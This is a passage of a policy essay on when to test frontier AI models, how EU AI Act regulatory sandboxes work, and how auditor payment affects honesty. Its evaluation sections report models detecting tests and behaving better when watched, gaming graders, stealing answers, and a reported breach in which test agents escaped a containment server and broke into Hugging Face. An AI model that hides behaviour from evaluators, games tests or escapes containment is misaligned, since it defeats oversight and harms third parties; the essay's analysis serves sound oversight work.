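The 30-day version delays sales by only 14 days if the developer is still finishing the model during the first 16. In the Anthropic example, that lowers the deferred revenue from about $550 million to $260 million.

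The 10-day version mostly detects problems that evaluators already know how to look for. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones. For example, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

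A short window is also bad at catching rare behaviour. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, and evaluators can make 200 runs a day. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The 30-day timetable has 14 days of testing, which allows 2,800 runs and gives a 94% chance. The 10-day timetable has three, which allows 600 runs and gives a 45% chance. If a second group shares the connection and halves the usage allowance, the chance over 14 days falls to 75%.

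Ten days may be enough for a small update to a model that the same evaluators already know. METR needed only two weeks to judge GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, which it had tested in July. The evaluator should be able to extend the window if something looks wrong, since a developer has an incentive to call every update small.

### Models that recognise a test

More days of testing do not help much if the model behaves well because it detects the test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, reported in November 2025 that this awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. His *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes models that searched for the grading program during tests and reasoned about what the grader would reward. Models did more covert harm when researchers directly removed this awareness and less when they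 added it.

If a model can tell it is being tested, repeating the test a thousand times only measures more precisely how it behaves when watched. Apollo Research therefore argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings. Records of the model's everyday work inside the company should also help, because those tasks are real.

METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its test environment. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them, and it says an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out. In METR's more recent *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

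### Four times to test

| When | Cost to the developer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Staff time, computing power, exposure of secrets; little or no delay to the launch | Late changes, finished safeguards, the behaviour of real users |
| One window before release | Deferred sales, and customers if a rival launches meanwhile | Harm during training and internal use; rare behaviour; much of what a model hides in tests |
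| Staged release | Sales to everyone outside the first group | Attacks that the first group has no reason to try |
| Monitoring after release | Little at first; possibly a shutdown later | Harm that nobody can undo |

OpenAI's pilot with outside assessors, which began in November 2026, shows how much more time assessors can get by testing during training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI examining training, evaluations and internal deployment. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for success.

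Access is still the weak point. Over 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's pilot but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

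In a staged release, the developer earns some money while it waits. OpenAI planned to follow its limited June preview of GPT-5.6 with a general release "in the coming weeks", according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The company complained that such restrictions keep its best tools from cyber defenders, among others. This is a fair objection to a long preview, though a developer can include defenders in the first group given access, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done.

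Monitoring after release avoids delaying the launch, but a serious flaw found at that stage can force a company to withdraw the model. The June shutdown kept Fable 5 off the market for 19 days, according to the dates in *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. That is almost twice as long as the short timetable, and customers were already using the model. Amazon reportedly found the flaw that prompted the government to act. If Anthropic had first released Fable 5 to a small group that included Amazon's researchers, those researchers might have found the flaw before the public launch.

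### The Hugging Face breach

In all four cases, the regulator needs to know when a model can first do damage. Hobbhahn argues that this point now comes before release. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", he wrote after OpenAI's models broke into the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access and could install software only through an intermediary server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

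*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems. In about late May, staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded similar conduct in training. One agent had exploited a vulnerability to copy the program it was supposed to recreate, and training counted this as a success.

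Two models were involved, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to selected partners. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test tied to release would never have covered it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident. This is right about the prototype but slightly too strong about Sol. METR published its findings on Sol the day before the June alert, and they included a case in which the model extracted hidden source code to get the expected answer. The model tried to steal answers in both cases. What METR could not examine in such a test was whether OpenAI's network would contain the model, or whether staff would stop a test that had gone wrong. (Apollo does embedded evaluations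 itself, so it has an interest in the argument.)

Hobbhahn's argument is strong for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their models also hacked real systems during tests before release. The argument is much weaker for misuse, because someone who wants help with a biological weapon usually has to wait until the model is released, unless they can steal it. The breach also happened with safeguards off, so Sol would probably have done less in its released form. Release is still an important point for safety checks, but it can't be the only one because a model can cause harm earlier.

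### Rules that apply only at release

A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover models kept inside the company, and it gives a developer some reason to keep its strongest model there. A regulator could add a second trigger, such as the first internal use of a model or the first checkpoint that scores above a set threshold on a hacking test.

The breach also suggests a less burdensome rule for dangerous tests. Before turning off a model's safeguards, a developer would have to show that the test environment can contain the model, list the events that must stop the test, and name someone with the authority to stop it. An alert like the one on 27 June would then stop the test until someone had explained the alert. This rule would slow research more than sales. OpenAI accepted slower research after the breach, when it introduced strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

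Safety tests triggered by internal use are harder to enforce than tests triggered by release, because outsiders can see when a company releases a model but cannot easily see when its staff start to use one. Enforcement requires records that an inspector can check, or evaluators who already work inside the company. Tests triggered by internal use should supplement those triggered by release, which are still the better safeguard against misuse.

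### Signs of a late or thin test

Readers can often tell from a developer's published account of a test whether the test could have affected the launch. Any one of the following signs may have an innocent explanation, but several together are reason to doubt the result.

- The evaluators had an early version, and the developer does not explain what changed afterwards. METR had an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days.
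- Several groups shared one rate-limited connection, or the account omits how many attempts they made at each task.
- The results appeared after launch. METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 12 March, five weeks after the model's release. The version under review was itself from 11 February, six days after release.
- The model remarked on being tested, and the evaluators do not report separately how it behaved in those runs.
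- The conclusion rests on the developer's assurances. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test, METR listed OpenAI's statements and said openly that it had not verified them. An account that does not separate such statements from test results is harder to trust.
- An evaluator had access but gave no verdict, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6, and the developer released the model on schedule.

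## Running a regulatory sandbox, and what sandboxes have achieved

Outside testers of a frontier model usually get a few weeks at most, while a project in a regulatory sandbox takes months. Suppose a start-up is building software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk use that needs a conformity assessment under the EU's AI Act. The start-up has ten staff and no lawyer, and it doesn't know how the Act's rules on data quality and human oversight apply to its software. In a sandbox, it can ask a public authority while it can still change the product.

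### When the sandboxes have to open

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. A country can also meet its duty by setting up a sandbox jointly with others or joining an existing one that gives its firms equivalent coverage.

The Omnibus allows the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, to open an EU-level sandbox but does not require it to. In January 2026 CMS described the Commission's proposal as providing for an EU sandbox from 2028 onwards, but the final text of Article 57 sets no date.

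National authorities also need detailed operating rules from the Commission, which published a draft in December 2025. The rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the EU's data protection supervisor commented on them (EDPS, 2026). The final version may differ on points that the Act leaves open, such as the deadline for exit reports.

The later deadline gives authorities more time to hire staff but could leave firms very little time before the rules apply. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, take effect on 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the start-up applies the same day, the authority may take until 2 November to decide. If agreeing on a plan takes another month, the supervised work would begin on the day the rules take effect. The start-up could still assess its own product and start selling it, but without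 the advice it had applied for.

### Getting in

Any company that develops an AI system, or plans to, can apply to join a sandbox. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) requires that the system not yet be on the market, unless the company is about to modify it substantially. The authority then considers whether the project faces a real regulatory difficulty, how much others could learn from it, and whether it serves the public interest. It also considers how innovative the product is and whether it is mature enough to succeed commercially.

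A firm can easily meet one of these criteria but not another. An early prototype may raise hard legal questions but give the authority little to test. A finished product is easy to test, but if the company has good lawyers, it may not need the help. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that the OECD recommends sandboxes for products at the top three levels of a nine-level scale of technical readiness. She also doubts that regulators can judge innovation well, since it lies outside their usual skills. Spain's first call for applicants gave innovation or technical complexity 20% of the marks.

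*Article 58*, reproduced as amended on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to answer applications within three months. Small firms take part for free, apart from exceptional costs. The draft lets authorities charge larger companies a fee in proportion to the cost, and requires a firm without an office in the EU to pay a fee and appoint a representative who can be held liable.

The Omnibus extended small firms' priority access and some of their other advantages to "small mid-caps". The law firm Steptoe describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A start-up that outgrows the small-firm limits therefore doesn't immediately lose all its advantages.

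Spain has shown that selection can take less than three months. Its first call closed on 30 January 2025, and the test environment opened on 3 April. Ahern reports that 44 projects applied and the authorities chose 12, or 27%. They deliberately picked a varied group, including a credit-rating tool, an early-warning system for incidents in crowds and software that compares job applications with the job's requirements.

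### The plan and the test

Under the draft, the firm and the authority must agree on a plan that sets out a timeline with an end date, the project's aims, the legal requirements it will examine and, where the risks warrant them, safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. One aim of the start-up's plan might be to find out whether the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The data protection authority must also take part because the software processes personal data.

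The test can be a simulation or involve real users. The start-up might begin with old applications whose outcome is known, then run its software alongside an employer's recruiters without using its ranking to decide who gets an interview. The Omnibus slightly simplifies the second stage by making the plan for the real-world test part of the sandbox plan.

A firm can also test on real users outside a sandbox, under Article 60 of the Act. This route first covered only the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the Omnibus extended it to AI in several kinds of regulated product, including medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for another group of products, which includes vehicles and aircraft. Under Article 60, a firm submits its plan to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the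 plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. For a firm that only wants to try out its product, this is probably faster than a sandbox. But the firm has no right to guidance, gets no exit report and isn't covered by the sandbox's protection from fines.

Data protection, consumer and equality law still apply in full inside the sandbox. Ahern finds the AI Act unclear about whether its own requirements apply there too, but concludes that the relevant ones probably do, since participants would otherwise not need a promise that they won't be fined. Article 59 allows some reuse of personal data to develop AI in the public interest, but Ahern reports a view that the conditions are too burdensome to attract many firms. Authorities must, however, use whatever discretion the law gives them to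 support innovation.

If the test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the firm has to reduce it. When no effective remedy exists, the authority can suspend the test or end the firm's participation, and must tell the AI Office. Under the draft, the authority can respond the same way if a firm breaks the terms of its plan.

The authority's power to suspend a firm applies to the sandbox test, not to the later launch. A suspended firm could in principle leave, declare its hiring software compliant and start selling it. But the authority would by then know about the fault, and it would keep its ordinary powers to act against products on the market. A sandbox is therefore more likely to change a release decision than its voluntary status suggests, but firms with doubtful products also have a reason to stay away.

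### What the firm takes away

Under the draft, the authority has two months after the project ends to deliver the exit report. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed. According to the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the outside organisations that certify some products) must take both documents "positively into account" and speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

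That promise helps some firms more than others. A medical device company that needs a certificate from a notified body may get it sooner. Our start-up checks its own hiring software, so it has no outside assessment to speed up. The report mainly helps it if an authority later questions the product.

| Issue | Position of a firm in an EU sandbox |
|---|---|
| Fines under the AI Act | None if it keeps to the plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith |
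| Fines under other laws, such as data protection | None under a law whose own regulator actively supervised the project and gave guidance |
| A finding that it broke the law | Still possible, without the fine |
| Damage to other people | The firm remains liable |
| Conformity assessment | Still compulsory for high-risk systems |

If the start-up's software unfairly rejects a candidate during a live test, the candidate may be able to sue, even though the authority approved the plan. Ahern thinks this may put firms off, and suggests requiring them to insure against harm to others. That seems better than removing liability, because the person harmed never chose to join the experiment. But a ten-person company may struggle to find a policy for a product nobody has used before.

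Some critics want the exit report to create a presumption of conformity, so that others would have to treat the product as compliant unless they could show otherwise. This would avoid examining the same product twice. The main objection is that a firm could use a short, friendly trial to make a risky product look safe. Another objection is that the authority would be approving a product it had helped to design. Luxembourg plans a compromise in which the sandbox offers "an assurance of compliance" but notified bodies still issue the certificate.

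### When a sandbox saves time

Whether all this brings a launch forward depends on how much of it happens while the firm is still developing its product. In months,

time saved = U + A − W

U is the time the firm would otherwise lose to legal uncertainty, including time spent rebuilding things it got wrong. A is the time the exit report saves in later checks. W is the time a finished product sits unsold because of the sandbox.

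Suppose U is five months and A is one month. The authority takes three months to decide and one to agree on the plan, the supervised work lasts six, and the exit report takes two. The total is twelve months. The decision periods are the legal maximums, and the other figures are assumptions.

| When the firm applies | W | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ten months before the product is finished, and it waits for the exit report | 2 months | 4 months earlier |
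| Ten months before the product is finished, and it launches without the report | 0 | 5 months earlier |
| When the product is finished | 12 months | 6 months later |

In the middle row, the firm gives up the one month the report would have saved (A is zero) but still finishes sooner, because waiting for the report would take two months. An authority that wants its exit reports to save firms time should write most of each report during the project. The draft encourages firms to talk to a notified body in parallel, which has a similar effect.

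The bottom row shows the risk of treating a sandbox as a final check. It also describes the position of a developer that already has a finished model and a launch date.

### Sandboxes that relax the law

Other governments have made different choices about how much legal relief to offer.

| Scheme | What the firm gets | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Help with technical testing, and no exemption from the law | Depends on the project |
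| Utah's AI learning laboratory | A negotiated agreement that can reduce fines and allow time to correct a breach | 12 months under the 2024 law, with one extension |
| Texas's AI sandbox | Waiver of specified state laws or licences during the test | Up to 36 months |
| The proposed US SANDBOX Act | Waiver or modification of federal regulations | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten |

Singapore focuses on testing. It pairs companies that use generative AI with specialist testers, and matched 17 companies with 16 testers in a 2025 pilot. This can help a firm that doesn't know how to check its chatbot for errors, but not a firm whose product is illegal.

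Utah negotiates the terms case by case. In January 2026 it announced an agreement that let the company Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI acted alone. Guidance alone could not have allowed this launch, because the law reserved the decision for a licensed professional. The staged review shows how a regulator can attach a safety condition to regulatory relief.

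Texas bars its attorney general and state agencies from punishing a sandbox participant for breaking a law the state has waived for the test. The state doesn't waive the core prohibitions in its own AI act, such as the ban on developing AI to encourage self-harm, and participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback. The federal SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go furthest, with waivers that could last ten years. A waiver that long is more like a parallel set of rules than a test, and competitors outside the scheme could reasonably complain.

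EU governments have become more willing to grant such relief, though not under the AI Act. On 9 September 2026 the Commission proposed a recommendation on sandboxes of all kinds. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) calls it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. Member states agreed on the common principles in early December. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that a sandbox may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The recommendation isn't binding and doesn't change Article 57.

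Regulators should choose between guidance and relief based on what is delaying the product. Relief can save years when a rule written for humans forbids a useful product. It saves no time when the firm doesn't understand the rule, and it takes protection away from the people on whom the firm tests its product.

### The evidence from finance

The best evidence that sandboxes help firms comes from financial technology, or fintech. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first fintech sandbox in 2016, after the government's chief scientific adviser suggested borrowing the idea from clinical trials. The FCA received 146 applications in the first year and accepted 50, of which 41 went on to testing. It reported in its own 2017 review that about 90% of the firms that tested in the first group continued towards a wider launch. But the review had no comparison group, and the FCA had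 picked firms that were ready to test.

Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche made a more careful comparison in *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2024). The FCA admitted a new cohort of firms roughly every six months, so the economists could compare the capital firms raised before and after entering with the capital that later cohorts raised over the same period. They also compared participants with similar firms that never entered.

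Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, relative to the comparison firms, and their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. The economists think the sandbox worked partly by reducing regulatory uncertainty and partly by giving investors information about firms they knew little about.

The choice of comparison group matters a great deal, as an example shows. Suppose 100 firms apply to a sandbox. Fifty are strong, each with a 60% chance of raising money, and 50 are weak, each with a 20% chance. The regulator admits 25 strong firms and five weak ones, and the sandbox has no effect on their chances.

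| | Firms | Expected to raise money | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 30 | 16 | 53% |
| Rejected | 70 | 24 | 34% |

A naive study would find that the sandbox improved a firm's chances by 19 percentage points, even though the whole difference came from the regulator selecting stronger firms. Comparing early with later cohorts removes much of this error, because both groups passed the same selection. Some error remains, because a firm may apply just when it is about to expand and look for investors anyway, and the regulator may admit the most promising firms first.

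Even if the 15% figure is right, it measures funding, not speed or safety. Investors might treat admission as a seal of approval and give sandbox firms money that would otherwise have gone to equally good firms outside. Ahern notes that there is little empirical research on the effects of sandboxes in general, and that policymakers surveyed by the World Bank gave mixed answers on whether sandboxes had increased competition.

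The result also applies only partly to AI. Many fintech firms can't legally trade without a licence, and the British sandbox gave them a route to one. Most AI firms don't need a licence. An EU sandbox gives them useful advice on a new AI-specific law, but that removes a smaller obstacle. The closest match to those fintech firms is probably an AI company in a field that already requires approval, such as medicine.

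### The evidence from AI sandboxes

Marcelin reports that in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines based on its experience with the 12 sandbox projects. If the guidelines are good, they may help more companies than the sandbox did, including the 32 applicants it turned away. The authorities promised participants permanent confidentiality for their trade secrets, which may explain why outsiders know little about how the 12 products changed.

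Norway's data protection authority has run a sandbox for AI and privacy since 2021. It chose four of the 25 applications in the first round, and projects typically lasted three to six months. The sandbox gives advice but no exemptions. In one project, the national welfare agency wanted to predict how long people would stay on sick leave. The exit report concluded that the agency could probably use such a tool to support its decisions. It found the agency's legal basis for training the tool on earlier patients' data less certain, which is useful to know but slows a project down.

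In December 2024 Britain's medicines regulator selected five technologies for the pilot of its AI Airlock, a sandbox for medical AI. It selected seven for the next round. Participants still need ordinary approval afterwards. In October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in which regulators could temporarily relax some rules, which would move Britain closer to the American schemes.

Nobody has measured whether the Spanish, Norwegian or British AI sandboxes affect how fast products reach the market or how safe they are. No study compares participants' launch dates, or the harm their products caused, with those of similar firms outside the sandboxes. There are believable accounts of sandboxes answering legal questions and improving guidance.

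One sandbox is too small to settle the matter. Suppose launch times among comparable firms vary with a standard deviation of six months. If Spain compared its 12 participants with the 32 rejected applicants, the standard error of the difference would be

6 × √(1/12 + 1/32) ≈ 2 months

so the sandbox would have to change launch times by about four months before anyone could tell the effect from chance. If 27 countries each had the same numbers and collected the same data, the standard error would fall to about 0.4 months, and an effect of less than one month would show up. The rejected firms would still be weaker on average, but researchers could reduce that problem by comparing firms just above and just below the cut-off.

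Article 57 already requires authorities to report every year on results, incidents and lessons, but it doesn't specifically require launch dates or data on firms the authorities rejected. Adding both to the common template would take very little work, and it should happen before the new sandboxes open because nobody will be able to reconstruct the figures properly afterwards.

### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

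Ahern groups the difficulties facing the EU's sandboxes under three headings, of which capacity is the most immediate. Supervisors need to understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights, and to work closely with each firm. If all 27 countries managed as many projects as Spain did in its first round, they would supervise 324 at a time. That would be useful for learning, but tiny compared with the number of firms that will need help. In finance, the World Bank found that innovation hubs, which answer firms' questions without supervising a test, can help far more firms, and sooner.

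In mid-2025 Ahern found one national sandbox in operation, in Spain, and five in active preparation. Four countries had announced firm intentions and 16 had published no detailed plans. The total is 26 because her lists omit Greece. Several countries will have made progress since then, but the count still helps to explain why governments wanted another year.

Coordination is harder because one product can fall under several laws. A hospital's scheduling software may concern the medical regulator and the data protection authority as well as the AI authority, and the firm is protected from fines only under laws whose regulators took an active part in the sandbox. A firm should therefore ask at the start which regulators will join. Authorities also have to keep their guidance consistent with that of their counterparts abroad and with technical standards, which were still unfinished when many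 authorities began planning. A firm that follows sandbox guidance will have wasted its time if the final standard requires something different.

Entry is voluntary, and Ahern doubts that the EU offers firms enough to attract them. They have to reveal trade secrets to officials who may also be advising their competitors, and they may reveal that they are far from complying. In return they get neither an exemption nor a certificate. Once the standards are ready, a firm that follows them will benefit from a presumption of conformity, which a sandbox can't give. Firms with simple questions can ask a national helpdesk or the AI Office, and those with money can hire a private company to run a similar test without a regulator present.

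Fixing one of these three problems can make another worse. More generous terms would attract more applicants than a small authority could supervise. Spain's sandbox offered no exemption from the law, yet it drew enough applicants to turn away nearly three-quarters of them. But it was the first AI Act sandbox, and its applicants may have been unusually keen.

### Choosing the laxest sandbox

Ahern shares Marcelin's concern that some firms will look for the least demanding sandbox. The Act gives them a reason to, because participation in any national sandbox must have the same legal effects throughout the EU. If a lenient authority advises the start-up that a light check for bias is enough, and the start-up follows that advice in good faith, it is protected from fines under the Act, even if a stricter authority would have demanded much more. The start-up's exit report also counts in every member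 state.

Mutual recognition helps honest firms, which would otherwise need a sandbox in each country. But unless authorities apply similar standards, it also gives firms more reason to choose a lenient sandbox. Countries may be tempted to offer leniency, since several see an early sandbox as a way to attract AI companies.

A firm can gain only so much by choosing between sandboxes, because it still has to meet the Act's requirements when it sells the product, and a notified body can reach its own conclusion. There is also no evidence that firms have done this yet. When Ahern counted the sandboxes, Spain had the only one, so firms had no alternative.

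Competition between sandboxes isn't always harmful. A firm that goes to Spain because the authority replies in two weeks is rewarding good administration. The concern is with firms that choose a sandbox because its authority asks fewer questions, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which motive a firm had.

Most of the proposed remedies aim to make authorities' standards more alike. The Commission's draft sets common selection criteria and requires authorities to consider templates from the AI Board, a body of member state representatives. Countries can also run joint sandboxes, and Ahern mentions that the EU could have chosen EU-wide sandboxes for particular sectors. These measures should help, but authorities that use the same templates may still differ in how strictly they supervise.

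Ahern's more promising suggestion is to make exit reports available centrally, so that authorities can see how others have interpreted the law. But under Article 57, the Commission and the AI Board can read an exit report only if the firm agrees, and the public can read it only if the firm and the authority both agree. A firm that picked a sandbox for its leniency has good reason to refuse. The draft partly addresses this by letting authorities publish key findings that aren't confidential, but a lenient authority may not want to. It would be better to require firms to let the AI Board read their exit reports, with trade secrets removed, as a condition of entry.

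The AI Board could also send the same invented case to several authorities and compare their advice. If one approved hiring software that five others would send back for more testing, the difference would be hard to dismiss. The comparison would not require any firm's consent and would work even while each sandbox has few participants.

### Who can gain speed, and why frontier developers stay away

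A sandbox is most likely to speed up a small company with a nearly finished high-risk product and a legal question it can't answer alone. It helps if the product will stay on sale for years, because a few months' preparation is then a small part of its commercial life. Companies that need an outside certificate have more to gain than those that assess themselves. Large companies with their own lawyers and testers gain less, and Ahern reports anecdotal evidence from advisers that they expect a sandbox to duplicate their work and prolong the process.

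Frontier developers are an extreme case because they replace their models so quickly. An authority may take three months to answer a sandbox application, which is longer than Fable 5 spent as Anthropic's newest version. A developer releasing at that pace could apply at launch and replace the model before receiving an answer.

The sandboxes cover AI systems, meaning products such as hiring software, and not the general-purpose models built into them. An authority can check whether hiring software treats applicants fairly by trying it out with one employer. It can't learn much this way about whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon or would break out of a test environment. The trial also does nothing about the developer's internal use of the model.

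Frontier developers probably couldn't use a national sandbox even for their products. National sandboxes are for systems under national supervision, and the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most systems whose provider also built the underlying model. A chatbot that runs on its developer's own model therefore belongs in the EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office may or may not open.

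That sandbox would be the first in Europe designed for companies that build both the model and the product. It would also have to give priority to small firms and small mid-caps, very few of which train their own general-purpose models. If places remained, a frontier developer might use one to bring a high-risk product to market, such as an agent that screens job applicants. But the AI Office's remit excludes AI in medical devices and other regulated products, where an exit report could save the most time.

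American sandboxes offer frontier developers little for a different reason. They waive rules, and few US federal rules restrict the release of a general-purpose model. The 30-day review window is voluntary. A frontier company might well apply for a waiver, as a start-up would, if it wanted its model to prescribe medicine or give regulated financial advice, but it would not need one to release the model itself.

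## Choosing, paying and informing an auditor

Frontier developers have little use for sandboxes, so outside scrutiny of these companies depends mainly on evaluators and auditors. In most industries that use private auditors, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, and one known for strictness may struggle to find new clients.

Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from one developer. The developer has a 90% chance of hiring it again after a clean report, but only a 40% chance after a critical one. A critical report then costs the auditor $500,000 in expected profit the following year. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five and always spots a false report, the penalty must exceed $2.5 million to make honesty more profitable. If someone other than the developer chooses next year's auditor, displeasing the developer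 doesn't reduce the auditor's expected profit, so a small penalty is enough.

An evaluator that refuses payment from developers, as METR does, still depends on them for access to their models, records and staff.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing the terms on which auditors work can make them more honest comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996, the state had required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the factory and the regulator.

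The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

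The researchers took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers drew lots to decide which auditor each factory got, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
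- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

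The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges re-measured pollution at some of those factories too, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could see how accurate each system's reports were.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They seem to have aimed for results that would not attract attention. For dust from boilers, they reported 73% of factories as just under the limit (at 75–100% of it) and 7% as over it. The re-checks found 19% just under the limit and 59% over it.

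The new system made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Auditors working under it still reported 39% of factories as just under the dust limit, while re-checks found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms. This is probably the most important result for AI, because it suggests that the false reports came more from the terms of the job than from a few dishonest firms. Hiring a respected auditor doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer can still drop that auditor the next year.

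About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

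The evidence on pollution is weaker than that on honesty. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine, including those factories' long records of violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that change probably had its own effect. But the changes depend on one another. A factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checks the readings. Re-checks do less good if the auditor still needs the factory to rehire it. Assigning auditors by lot achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking samples. A government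 that adopts only the cheapest of the four changes should expect a much smaller improvement.

Finance has a similar problem, since credit rating agencies often charge the companies whose debt they rate. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Reforms have mostly left this arrangement in place. In 2002 the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies. Three former heads of the securities regulator had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

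### What may not carry over to AI

Re-checks work for pollution measurements because two people with the same equipment should get roughly the same number. AI has no measure that is as widely accepted. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, so two honest auditors could disagree widely. If their pay depended on agreement, they might copy each other's methods. Re-checks would be more useful for plain facts, such as whether the auditor tested the same version that customers received, or whether anyone investigated a security alert.

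AI also has far fewer qualified auditors than Gujarat, where 42 firms worked on the audits in the first year and more wanted to join than the system had room for. OpenAI's pilot with embedded assessors uses four research groups, and it would be hard to find many more with the same skills. If a regulator assigned auditors at random from four groups, each group would still have a good reason to please every developer, because it would expect to work with all of them before long. The regulator would also hesitate to disqualify a group, because that would remove a quarter of the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise, which would let smaller specialists take part. A government could also license auditors, although a licence alone would not change who pays them.

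With so few developers, re-checking 20% of audits would mean visiting about one company a year. Re-checking 20% of the findings at every company would be better. The Gujarat colleges similarly repeated individual measurements instead of whole audits.

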